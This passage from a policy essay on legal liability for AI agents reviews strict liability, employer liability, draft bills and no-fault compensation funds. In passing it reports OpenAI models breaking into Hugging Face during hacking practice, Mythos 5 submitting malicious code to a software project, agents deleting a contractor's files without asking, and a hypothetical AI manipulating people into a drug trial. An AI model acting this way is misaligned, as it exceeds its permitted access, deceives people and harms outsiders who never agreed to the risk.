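The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It has not become law, and it will lapse on January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless Congress passes it first. If it lapses, its sponsors could introduce it again.

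## The view that whoever runs a risky AI pays, careful or not

A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot gets nothing under negligence or product liability if nobody was careless and the robot had no defect. Full strict liability would make whoever runs the robot pay her anyway. The basic case for extending this rule to AI, given in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), is that it would move the risk from society to the companies seeking the revenue. Courts already apply similar rules to explosives, tigers and employees' mistakes, and a learning agent resembles each in some ways.

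### Reservoirs and explosives

The English rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner hired competent contractors to build a reservoir. They failed to seal some old mine shafts under the site, and the water broke through and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords made him pay. Anyone who puts land to an unusual use by keeping something there that is likely to do damage if it escapes is liable for the damage its escape causes.

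Later English judges narrowed the rule so far that it would help neither the pedestrian nor the contractor whose files the office agent deleted. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords treated the rule as protecting only interests in land, so it doesn't cover claims for personal injury.

American courts apply strict liability to personal injuries as well. The Restatement of 1977 lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. The table applies them to the office agent, the robot, and a model that practises hacking while it has a way to reach the internet, as OpenAI's models did before they broke into Hugging Face.

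| Factor | Office agent | Delivery robot on trial | Model practising hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Yes, at first | Moderate | Yes |
| Harm likely to be great | Seldom | Sometimes | Possibly |
| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | Partly true; backups help | Partly true; slowing down helps | Doubtful; a sealed test would help |
| Activity uncommon | No | Yes, in most towns | Yes |
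| Unsuitable place | No | Arguable | Yes, on a live network |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | No | Probably not | Unclear |

In the earlier example with 20 boundaries, the office agent has an 18% chance of crossing at least one on its first task, which is a high risk. But most of the losses are small, and a court weighing all six factors would probably not treat office agents like explosives. The hacking test is a much better candidate for strict liability.

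Even there, the third factor could defeat the claim. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. OpenAI could escape strict liability by making the same argument about its leaking test environment, but it would come close to admitting negligence.

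The rule also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a nearby farm into killing their young. Washington's supreme court refused to apply strict liability because flying debris and shock waves are what make blasting dangerous. If a model trained to find security flaws deleted a stranger's files while tidying a folder, its developer could similarly argue that this isn't the kind of harm that makes the model dangerous. People who approach the danger for their own benefit usually can't use the rule either. That would stop most users and deployers from recovering under it, but not the contractor or the pedestrian.

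### One free bite, or 20

The keeper of a tiger pays when it mauls someone, however strong the cage was. Under the traditional rule for dogs and other tame animals, a careful owner pays only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the animal had a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. Lawyers call this the one-bite rule, although a careless owner can be liable for the first bite too. Many American states have replaced the rule by statute. In California, for example, even a careful owner pays for a dog's first bite.

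A new agent is like a tiger in that its developer knows beforehand that it will do some damage. It is more like a dog in that the damage is usually minor and nobody knows which bad habits it has. If courts treated agents like dogs, they would have to decide how the one-bite rule applies to an agent with 1,000 identical copies.

When one copy of an agent deletes an outsider's files, the developer learns something about every copy, whereas a dog owner learns little about other people's dogs from one bite. It seems fair to count the developer as a keeper when it runs the model on its own servers and can retrain or withdraw it. If it does count as one, it loses its free bite for the other 999 copies at the same moment. A firm that deploys one of those copies may not know about an accident at another company, so it would still have its free bite until somebody told it.

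The result also depends on how a court describes the agent's tendency. With perfectly shared lessons, the copies commit 20 breaches at $5,000 each. If the court treats every boundary as involving a separate tendency, the developer owes nothing and the victims bear the full $100,000. If it decides that the first breach showed that the agent acts without checking whom it might hurt, the developer is excused only for that breach and pays $95,000 for the rest. Dog law favours the broader description, so an owner whose dog has bitten a postman can't claim to be surprised when it bites a plumber.

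Once a developer knows of a first breach, the one-bite rule is harsher than negligence. In the earlier example, a five-hour delay in sharing corrections led to about 1,000 more breaches. A court might well find that delay reasonable, and under negligence the developer would then owe nothing for those breaches. Under the one-bite rule, a developer that knew of each first breach immediately would owe about $5 million.

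### New employees

An employer pays for harm its employees carelessly cause at work, even if it hired and trained them well. The employer is strictly liable, but only if an employee was careless. For an AI agent, the test would be whether a person who did the same thing would have been careless. A human assistant who permanently deleted the contractor's files because of their names, without asking anyone, probably would have been, but one who cleared a cache that nobody knew held finished work would not. The contractor would therefore recover the $40,000 in the original file case but not in the variation.

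On this view, an AI's inexperience would be no excuse. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a woman on her third driving lesson hit a lamp post and injured her instructor, and England's Court of Appeal judged her by the standard of a competent driver. By that reasoning, a firm couldn't defend its AI agent on the grounds that the agent had been in use for less than a month.

Employers may also have to pay for behaviour they never wanted. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship turned some valve wheels and flooded part of a dry dock. The court made the government, his employer, pay for the damage. Judge Henry Friendly reasoned that an enterprise can't fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents characteristic of its activities. Crossing unstated limits is characteristic of an agent that is still learning them.

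It is less clear who the employer is. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a paper mainly about criminal law, points out that an ordinary agency relationship has two parties, while an AI agent also has a developer who sets its abilities and limits. The closest human parallel is a temporary worker whom a staffing agency trains and lends to a client. Courts usually ask who controlled the work at the time. In the file case, that was the firm, which chose the folder and the task. In the robot case, it may have been the developer, if its software chose the route and speed.

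The new employee is the best of the three comparisons for an ordinary office agent. Like a new employee, the agent gets instructions in plain language and has access to other people's things, and most of its mistakes cost no more than a business can afford. The tiger comparison fits a model practising hacking.

### Risks that run only one way

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher defended strict liability on grounds of fairness rather than deterrence. He argued that people may demand compensation for harm from risks greater than, and different in kind from, the ones they impose in return. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other compensation unless at fault. A pilot who harms people on the ground owes them compensation even without fault, because they pose no comparable risk to the pilot.

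Under this view, the pedestrian has a good claim. So does the contractor, unless the contractor also runs agents that work in other companies' folders. As more businesses do that, the risks they impose on each other will become more equal, and Fletcher's argument will weaken for them but not for people who only walk down the street.

Fletcher allowed excuses, including unavoidable ignorance. This excuse seems weak for a developer that didn't know about a custom on one street. Fletcher's argument concerns the risk a person imposes, and the developer knew it was exposing strangers to some risk of this kind, even though it didn't know where the accident would happen.

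### A task worth $1.50

Suppose a firm can run one more trial task with its agent. The task is worth $1.50 to the firm but, even with every reasonable precaution, is expected to cause $2 of harm to outsiders. Under negligence, a court normally asks only whether the firm took those precautions. If the firm took them, it owes nothing, so it runs the task, and the firm and outsiders together end up 50 cents worse off on average. Under strict liability, the firm expects to owe $2, so it doesn't run the task.

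The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that negligence rules make people careful in what they do, while strict liability also affects how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the shop because the view is nicer. Few judges would let a jury find the detour negligent, however many extra pedestrians it put at risk.

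Now suppose the trial task also produces knowledge worth $1 to other companies and their customers. The total benefit is $2.50, so the task is worth running. Strict liability still stops it, because the firm receives none of the extra dollar.

| | No knowledge for others | $1 of knowledge for others |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's result under negligence | +$1.50 | +$1.50 |
| Firm's result under strict liability | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
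| Result for everyone together | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |

Only negligence therefore gives the right result when the task teaches others something, and only strict liability does otherwise. Shavell, quoted by Ramakrishnan, proposes combining strict liability with a subsidy. A payment of 60 cents would leave the firm ten cents ahead and the victims' claims intact. A firm that could earn 60 cents from the knowledge, for instance by charging for a better agent, wouldn't need the subsidy. Strict liability is thus most likely to stop trials whose lessons competitors can use without paying.

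The subsidy is hard to target. If the firm also gets 60 cents for a task that teaches nobody anything, it runs that task too, and the public pays for a net loss. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature could match payments to the unpredictable benefits of a general-purpose technology. A large general grant wouldn't help much, because the developer would still have a reason to switch off any useful ability that might lead to claims. Paying for each published lesson might work better than paying for each task. A regulator could check whether a report describes a boundary that other developers didn't know about, although someone would still have to set a price for the lesson.

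### Gabriel Weil and the harm nobody could pay for

Gabriel Weil has developed the best-known argument for treating advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares building frontier systems to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. When a driver runs someone over, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drinking, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a large vehicle. Weil expects courts to treat developers the same way, asking whether they ran the usual tests but not whether they should have released a system they didn't understand.

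In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil adds that some failures come from behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent. Weil argues that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" in these cases because no court can name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who defends negligence, thinks this is wrong as a matter of law, because a court can find that the decision to release a system was itself careless. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people couldn't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play it there at all. Pennsylvania's supreme court similarly held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take.

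Ramakrishnan's answer still leaves unpaid the people hurt by a careful release that was worth making. Weil's rule would compensate them.

Weil's second proposal deals with disasters too large for any company to pay for. If a disaster would already bankrupt a developer, one ten times worse would cost it no more. Weil would therefore have courts award punitive damages, beyond the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that could easily have turned into such a disaster. In Weil's example, an AI recruiting patients for a risky drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. The harm is small enough for a court to handle, but it shows that the system will deceive people, and a more strategic system might have waited for a bigger opportunity.

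Suppose a developer could pay at most $10 billion, and its work risks a $1 trillion catastrophe. About $990 billion of the harm would go unpaid. If 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, a court could add $990 million to the damages for each near miss, which the developer could afford. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the court would have to add $99 billion each time, and the first award would bankrupt the developer. Weil accepts this limit and says that if near misses prove rare, the government may need to approve AI systems before release, as it does with medicines.

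The British test in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project looks like the sort of near miss Weil has in mind. The maintainer and the student who raised the alarm lost only a little time, so ordinary damages would be tiny. By contrast, an office agent that deletes the wrong folder wouldn't justify a punitive award, because nothing about the mistake suggests the risk of a much larger accident.

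American law would need to change substantially for this to work. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, while Weil would base them on the size of the risk. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will satisfy the Constitution. An award of $990 million on top of $1,000 in lost time would be 990,000 times the compensation. Weil could point out that courts may consider the harm that conduct was likely to cause as well as the harm it did, but an award this large would stretch that argument a long way.

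### Three draft laws

A legislature could declare certain AI work abnormally dangerous, which would settle a question that courts find hard. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, does this for developing, training and releasing frontier models. It applies to developers that have used more than about 10^26 arithmetic operations in a training run, and only to models capable of causing a catastrophe.

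Under the bill, the developer would pay for catastrophic harm without proof of fault or defect. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and that developer could then seek a share from the others. Deployers and users would owe nothing under the bill, though they could still be liable under other laws.

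A developer couldn't escape liability by showing that the model had acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. It could still deny that its model caused the harm, or show that the model's contribution was too remote. Contracts couldn't waive a victim's claim or make a customer cover the developer's liability, so the uncapped indemnity that consumers give Anthropic would be void for these claims. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) justifies these limits on contracts on the grounds that developers push liability onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the model.

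Neither the contractor nor the pedestrian could use the bill for an isolated accident. However, the property threshold applies to total damage over 12 months. If just over 25,000 contractors each lost $40,000 worth of files to one developer's models in a year, the total would pass $1 billion, assuming courts treat files as property. Whether each contractor could use the bill would then depend on how many others had suffered the same loss.

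An earlier proposal by the same organisation would do more for ordinary victims. The Future of Life Institute (2024) recommended strict liability for the most advanced general-purpose systems, and a presumption of negligence for harm caused by systems one level below. The developer of a lower-level system would have to prove that it had been careful, so the pedestrian wouldn't have to find the near-miss reports in its files. But a developer that had been careful would still owe her nothing.

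Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act), which concerns harm that AI agents cause, on October 7, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. That would remove the most important defence in the robot case. In the file case, the definition of harm would matter just as much, because a strict rule would do little for the contractor if lost work didn't count as harm.

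A third text, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The word "unintended" could cause disputes over whose intent counts. The office agent meant to delete the files it deleted, and the employee had asked it to tidy the folder, but neither the employee nor the developer wanted it to destroy a contractor's work. If the clause refers to what the developer wanted, it covers nearly every breach an agent commits while learning. The contractor and the pedestrian would then both have a strong claim, provided the final wording doesn't exempt careful developers.

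### Whether AI is too common or too useful

Under the Restatement of 2010, an activity in common usage can't be abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan expects this rule to defeat claims against developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most agents, because more and more companies will be able to build highly capable ones. One reply is that developing AI is a different activity from using it, since over a billion people use AI but only a small number of companies build the most advanced models. However, the Restatement treats electricity transmission as common even though few companies do it, because nearly everyone receives the power, and a court could easily apply the same reasoning to AI.

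A better reply is that a new kind of agent is uncommon during its trial, when its developer knows least about it, so the law could impose strict liability then and relax it later. Something like this happened with aviation, which the first Restatement classed as ultrahazardous in 1938. Most American courts later returned to negligence for damage on the ground as flying became ordinary and much safer. Shavell would not relax the rule at all, because if the aim is to make people count the harm they cause, it makes little sense to exempt common activities, which cause most of it.

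The defence that a risky technology is useful is also old. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam engine travelling along an English road set fire to a farmer's haystack. The court said that the owner of a profitable machine should pay for the damage it does, and should stop using it if the profits can't cover that damage. Weil and a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI give much the same reply. The commentary argues that companies overproduce risks they don't have to pay for. Weil argues that if an AI's benefits exceed its harms, the developer and its customers should be willing to cover the harms through higher prices.

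That holds only if the developer and its customers receive all the benefits. The trial task that earned $1.50 and gave others $1 worth of knowledge failed this test, although it was worth running. Ramakrishnan also points to vaccines, which benefit people who don't buy them so much that liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market.

### When the developer can't control the use

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can run and modify them. They can't recall the copies or supervise their use. Kahn names possible damage to open-source AI as one of the main drawbacks of strict liability. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly modifies a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and finds it hard to believe that a court would hold the original developer liable without some reason to distrust the university. American courts have generally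 refused to hold gun sellers strictly liable for an abnormally dangerous activity, reasoning that the danger comes from improper use.

Supporters can reply that the developer chose to publish the model, and that being unable to recall it is a reason to be more careful beforehand. As a compromise, the Future of Life Institute's bill makes such developers liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after release. Requiring foreseeability would bring back much of the argument that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

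Learning further weakens the case for this kind of liability. A developer that hosts its own agents sees at least some of the accidents and can correct every copy, but one that has published its weights may never hear of an accident and can't make anyone install a correction. Making that developer pay would compensate the victim but would do less to prevent the next breach. The firm running the copy can usually do more to prevent it, so the employer analogy, under which whoever directs the work is liable, is more sensible here.

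Hosted agents raise a milder version of the same problem, because customers choose the tasks and permissions. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as saying it is unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do. If developers had to pay for harm caused by their customers' choices, some might prefer to run the delivery business themselves and keep control of the robots. Kahn also lists this as a drawback.

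### Office agents are not explosives

Most agents sort files, answer messages and buy things, and it is hard to call those tasks abnormally dangerous. Limiting the rule to agents with dangerous abilities is also difficult, because those abilities differ by degree. Ramakrishnan asks where a court would draw the line between a model that can attack a power grid by itself, one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, and one that finds flaws in simple code. The court would end up weighing risks against benefits, much as it does under negligence.

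Ramakrishnan would instead let juries infer negligence when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by stealing or by encouraging a user's suicide. That would help Hugging Face more than the pedestrian, whose accident involved no obvious malfunction.

But supporters of strict liability don't need the comparison with explosives. Employers pay for the mistakes of clerks as well as those of demolition crews, and Shavell's argument applies even to a $2 harm. Fletcher's argument depends on whether one party imposes a risk on another without facing a similar risk in return, which can be true even when the risk isn't enormous. These arguments support a modest rule under which whoever directs an agent's work pays outsiders for the ordinary accidents of its learning phase. The firm would then owe the contractor $40,000 even for the files in the cache, which it wouldn't owe under the employer analogy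 alone. None of the three drafts contains this rule, because all of them place liability on the developer.

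## The view that the injured should be paid without proving fault, as in clinical trials

Even under strict liability, the contractor and the pedestrian would have to identify a defendant, sue it and hope it could pay. Under no-fault compensation, they would apply to a fund or an insurer and prove only that the AI caused them a loss. The main precedent comes from medical research, where lawyers and philosophers have debated since the 1960s what society owes people hurt in properly run experiments.

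### The argument from fairness

A 1982 report by a presidential commission on medical ethics gives one of the fullest American versions of the argument (Federal Register, 1982). Experiments injure a few people however carefully researchers run them, and everyone benefits from the results. Without compensation, the injured must cover their own medical bills and lost wages, while people who contributed nothing enjoy the new treatments. The commission drew on the philosophers H.L.A. Hart and John Rawls's principle that anyone who accepts the benefits of a cooperative scheme should also do their share.

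The philosopher James Childress set out three conditions under which society owes an injured person compensation, even if nobody did anything wrong. The person accepted a position of risk or was forced into it, the activity benefits society, and society conducts, sponsors or mandates the activity through the government. A country compensates wounded soldiers on the same basis, whether they volunteered or were drafted.

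The usual objection is that research volunteers consent to the risk. H. Tristram Engelhardt, another philosopher, wrote that free and informed consent seems in most cases to waive any moral claim to damages, although he favoured compensation. The commission described such a waiver as a "gift of security". If volunteers can give researchers their time and put up with discomfort without pay, it is hard to see why they can't also agree to forgo compensation for an injury.

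The commission found this less convincing than the argument from fairness, because volunteers rarely get to choose between a trial with compensation and one without. Mariner, in *Compensation for Research Injuries*, adds that agreeing to a physical risk is different from agreeing to bear its financial cost, and that nobody can accept a risk that was unknowable when the trial began. This last point also applies to unstated boundaries. The law also forbids some waivers that people would willingly sign. The commission noted, for example, that employers can't ask workers to give up their right to workers' compensation.

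### A user and a bystander

The argument is weaker for an AI user than for a research volunteer. A subscriber gets a useful service, much like a patient who joins a trial because it offers the best chance of a cure. The commission thought fairness was not a major concern in the case of such patients. If the agent stores what it learned only in that subscriber's notes, other people don't benefit from the accident, so they owe the subscriber nothing. The subscriber has a better claim if the developer passes the lesson on to all its customers.

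Consent also counts for more with a user, since the terms of service explicitly put the risk on the subscriber. But the commission's doubt about choice still applies. In a footnote, it imagined a researcher who accepts only volunteers willing to buy their own injury insurance for about $1.50. The consent view would call this fair, though many people would find it a strange way to treat a volunteer. An AI developer could meet the objection by selling its agent at $20 a month without compensation and $21 with it, so that anyone who chose the cheaper version would really have accepted the financial risk.

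The pedestrian in the robot case never enrolled in anything, so nobody can say she waived compensation. Mariner cites Swazey and Glantz, who distinguish between seeing research subjects as heroes, gift-givers, victims or contractors. A user resembles a contractor, who is entitled to what a fair bargain provides. The pedestrian is closer to a victim, and victims have a strong moral claim, especially when society has benefited from what happened to them.

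Childress's third condition is harder to satisfy, because a private business ran the robot for profit. This matters more for who should pay her than for whether anyone should. The developer added the driveway only to its own map, so most of the benefit went to the developer and its customers, which gives them a stronger duty to contribute than taxpayers have.

A careful cyclist who hit the same pedestrian at the same driveway would normally owe her nothing, so it seems odd that she should be paid because a robot hit her instead. Mariner calls this a problem of horizontal justice, and it affects every scheme that covers only one cause of injury. Supporters could answer it better by basing her claim on the risk than on what the accident taught the robot's developer, which would give a second person hit at that driveway a weaker claim than the first. A trial volunteer who suffers a known side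 effect deserves compensation as much as the first person to suffer it, because researchers exposed both of them to the risk for the sake of the results.

### What injured trial participants receive

US federal rules require researchers to tell people, in any study with more than minimal risk, whether treatment or compensation will be available if they are injured. The rules don't require anyone to provide either, according to *Fair payment and just benefits to enhance diversity in clinical research*. *Research Participant Bill of Rights* reports that more than half of US research institutions offer no compensation, though its figures run only to 2012. *Capacity for ethical and regulatory review of herbal trials in developing countries* quotes a standard statement, similar to American ones, warning participants that care for an injury "will not be free of charge" even if the study caused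 it.

The 1982 commission considered compensation desirable but couldn't tell how much it was needed, so it recommended small tests of several systems. Mariner reports that nobody ran them. In 2011 a later presidential commission concluded in *Moral Science* that injured participants should not individually bear the cost of treating harm that research had caused. It too lacked good data on how many people were hurt and how many went unpaid, and it asked the government to study whether the United States needed a national compensation system, which the country still doesn't have.

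The European Union's law on clinical trials, *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), goes further and requires every member state to have a compensation system for "any damage" a participant suffers as a result of a trial. Under Article 76, the system can be insurance, a guarantee or something equivalent, and it must suit the size of the risk. The consent rules, in *Protection of Subjects and Informed Consent*, require researchers to tell participants about the system. Article 76 doesn't expressly say that fault is irrelevant, so whether participants must prove it depends on national law.

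Under guidelines from Britain's pharmaceutical industry association, a company should pay for serious and lasting injuries that a trial probably caused, even without proof of negligence. Healthy volunteers in the earliest trials are promised this in their contract, while patients in later trials get only an assurance "without legal commitment". The amounts should roughly match what an English court would award.

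India fixes the amount by formula. Under its New Drugs and Clinical Trials Rules of 2019, the sponsor of a trial that causes a death pays

B × F × R ÷ 99.37.

B is a base amount of 800,000 rupees. F depends on age and falls from 228.54 at 16 or younger to 99.37 at 65 or older. R reflects how ill the person was beforehand, from 0.5 for a terminally ill patient to 4 for a healthy volunteer. For a healthy volunteer aged 30, F is 207.98, and the payment is

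800,000 × 207.98 × 4 ÷ 99.37 ≈ 6.7 million rupees.

The family of a terminally ill patient of the same age would receive an eighth of that, about 837,000 rupees. For a permanent disability, the rules multiply the death payment by 90% and by the degree of disability, so a healthy 30-year-old left 50% disabled would receive about 3 million rupees. The drug regulator decides whether the trial caused the injury. The formula makes payments predictable, but it does not account for what the person earned.

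A company's promise to pay the injured is worth little if the company fails. In March 2006, six healthy men in a London trial received TGN1412, an antibody developed by a small German company, TeGenero. Within hours, all six had a violent immune reaction that led to multiple organ failure. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. Britain's medicines regulator found no dosing or manufacturing error that explained the reaction, and concluded that the most likely cause was an unpredicted effect in humans. TeGenero became insolvent that summer. Its insurance for the trial reportedly totalled £2 million for all six men, and they had to hire lawyers to seek further compensation.

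Guaranteed compensation can also slow research. *A python's embrace* (Winters, 2026) examines a trial of a familiar malaria drug as protection against COVID-19. Extra insurance policies cost the trial more than £110,000 and delayed approval by up to nine months in some countries. The trial was recruiting participants in only two countries when vaccines arrived in early 2021. Much of the delay came from demands for a separate local policy in each country, which a single common fund would avoid.

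### Consent without compensation in the EU AI Act

The EU applies similar rules to some tests of AI on real people. The AI Act's *Article 60* lets companies test high-risk AI systems, including those for sensitive decisions such as hiring, outside the laboratory before releasing them. An amending regulation extended Article 60 to AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates that regulation to July 2026.

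| | Clinical trials | AI tests under Article 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Regulator, after scientific and ethical review | Market regulator; 30 days' silence usually counts as approval |
| Length | Set in the trial's protocol | Six months, with one extension of up to six more |
| Consent | Informed, including about risks and compensation | Informed, including about "possible inconvenience" |
| Serious incidents | Report to the authorities | Report; reduce the danger at once, or suspend or end the test |
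| Compensation | Required system | Ordinary liability law |

The drafters seem to have borrowed the consent rules from medicine. Both laws let participants withdraw "without any resulting detriment and without having to provide any justification". But the list of what an AI company must tell them, reproduced in RGPD's *Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions*, includes neither risks nor compensation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141*, which explains the purpose of these rules, doesn't include compensation among the guarantees either. Article 60 makes the company liable for damage during a test "under applicable Union and national liability law". An injured participant therefore has the same claims as anyone else and must also prove carelessness or a defect.

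Defenders of the Act can say that AI tests are usually much less dangerous than drug trials. Article 60 also requires that people be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions. This safeguard works well for a job applicant, whose application a person can reconsider, but it can't undo a physical injury such as a broken wrist. A new provision, Article 60a, lets countries allow tests of AI in vehicles, aircraft and certain other products. Under the AI Act, national rules for these tests must keep the provisions on consent, incident reports and liability, but need not keep the one on reversible decisions. The Act therefore drops this safeguard for products that can badly injure people, and it doesn't guarantee compensation instead. A country could add compensation to its own rules, which must ensure a high level of protection for health and safety.

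The consent rules also cover only people who participate in a test. If asking for consent would prevent police from testing a system, they may test it without consent, but the test must not have any negative effect on the people involved. The Act doesn't extend this protection to passers-by. The pedestrian would probably not count as a participant in the robot's trial, so the company wouldn't need to ask for her consent or tell her anything.

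The contractor would get even less from the Act, because an agent that tidies office folders is almost certainly not high-risk. Hugging Face would also get less, but for a different reason. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an exclusion for research and testing before release, which applies unless the test takes place in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's exercises were supposed to stay in a closed environment.

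Countries must also have at least one regulatory sandbox for AI running by 2 August 2027, under Article 57 of the AI Act. Regulators can suspend a test there if nobody can adequately reduce a significant risk. A company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines, but it remains liable to third parties under ordinary law. The Act doesn't settle whether following the plan would count as reasonable care. If a court decided that it did, a victim whose only claim was negligence would lose.

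### The American vaccine programme

The United States has a no-fault scheme for vaccine injuries. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. A tax on vaccines funds the program. The rate is 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella dose is taxed $2.25. People file claims against the government, and court officials called special masters decide them.

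A table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If a claim matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine was the cause unless the government proves otherwise. For any other injury, the claimant has to prove that the vaccine caused it. The programme covers medical costs and lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. It usually pays the claimant's lawyer too, even if a reasonable claim fails. Claimants must try the programme first. They can then reject its decision and sue the manufacturer, but not over the vaccine's design, because the U.S. Supreme Court barred such lawsuits in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011).

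By 2025 people had filed about 28,000 claims. The programme had decided roughly 25,000 of them and compensated about half. Haykel puts total payments at over $4 billion, and more recent government figures exceed $5 billion. The law sets a target of 240 days for a decision, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken years. By then nearly all new claims concerned injuries not listed in the programme's table, so each side used medical experts to argue about causation, much as in an ordinary lawsuit.

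If an AI compensation fund listed boundaries, it would miss the unstated ones. It could instead list kinds of damage, such as deleted files, unauthorised purchases and collisions. Causation should also be easier to prove than with vaccines, because a log can record which program deleted a file and when, while nobody can usually observe a vaccine causing an illness.

### A fund for AI agents

In a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel calls liability the "stick", immunity the "carrot", and no-fault compensation the "net". Haykel doesn't draft a complete scheme, but the report's suggestions and the medical precedents are enough to sketch one.

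Developers would pay most of the money through a charge on each task, because they can spread the cost across all their customers and correct every copy of an agent. Deployers could pay a smaller charge that rises with the access they give an agent, since the developer doesn't choose which folders the agent can open. Membership would have to be compulsory. Haykel warns that the safest developers might leave a voluntary fund to avoid subsidising the others, and the charge would then rise for those who stayed.

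The fund would cover people and small businesses that neither deployed nor used the agent, including the contractor and the pedestrian. Consumers who used an agent themselves could claim for serious losses. Large deployers could not claim, because they can negotiate over price. The fund should cover an agent's accidents whenever they happen. If it covered only an agent's first year, as a learning phase, a developer that releases a new model every few months would never leave that phase.

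The definition of a covered injury needs more care. In 1977, a US government task force proposed that research subjects be compensated only for "excess" injury, beyond what their illness and its usual treatment would have caused. For an AI agent, the equivalent baseline is the harm a competent person would have caused doing the same job. By that measure, the contractor's entire $40,000 loss is excess in the original file case, but none of it is in the variation with the cache. Treating the agent like an employee gives the same result.

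That result has some logic, because the loss didn't depend on using an AI. But the fund would have to decide how a careful person would have behaved, which is close to the question of fault the scheme was meant to avoid. The fund could instead compare the loss with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. It would then pay the contractor in both versions, which would cost more in total. This simpler comparison seems better for outsiders, who had no say in whether a person or an agent did the work.

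To prove causation, the contractor would show that the files existed and that the agent had permission to delete them. The fund would then presume that the agent was responsible unless the logs showed otherwise. If the firm or the developer had failed to keep logs, the presumption would stand. If nobody could identify the agent's developer, as Hugging Face couldn't at first, the fund would pay and investigate afterwards.

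The fund could pay medical bills and lost wages in full and use a table of fixed sums for pain. Lost work has no standard price, but the cost of redoing it is a reasonable measure. If the contractor needs 500 hours at $80 an hour, the cost is $40,000. A minimum claim of perhaps $100 would keep administration from costing more than the payments. It would also exclude Geoffrey Fowler's loss of $31.43 on eggs, which the developer could refund.

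Existing schemes differ on whether the injured can also sue. The University of Washington has a no-fault plan for its research participants. Winters reports that participants who use it must give up their right to sue, and that it caps payment for medical expenses and economic losses at about $10,000, in addition to free care at the institution. Those would be bad terms for the contractor. Mariner argues that research sponsors should stay liable for negligence, because carelessness is not an inherent risk of research.

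Haykel describes a better model, the American fund for oil spills. It pays victims when the company responsible can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from that company. An AI fund could pay the contractor within weeks and sue the developer later if it found evidence of carelessness in the logs. It could also pay for experts the contractor could hardly afford alone. Victims could still sue for any loss above the fund's limits.

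Nobody yet knows what such a fund would cost. Haykel points out that insurers lack data on how often agents cause harm, and that the harms vary more than those from vaccines or oil spills. Haykel suggests that the federal government could help collect this data by setting up an incident reporting programme, and that compensation could start with a narrow pilot, such as one covering unauthorised transactions by financial agents. The 1982 commission also wanted pilots, so legislators would be wise to set a date and a budget for them.

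### Whether a common fund makes developers careless

If developers share the cost of all accidents, each has less reason to prevent its own. Suppose 100 developers each run 1,000 copies of the agent from the earlier example for 500 tasks, and the copies don't share lessons. Each developer causes about $99 million of harm. If the fund charges them equally, each pays about $99 million.

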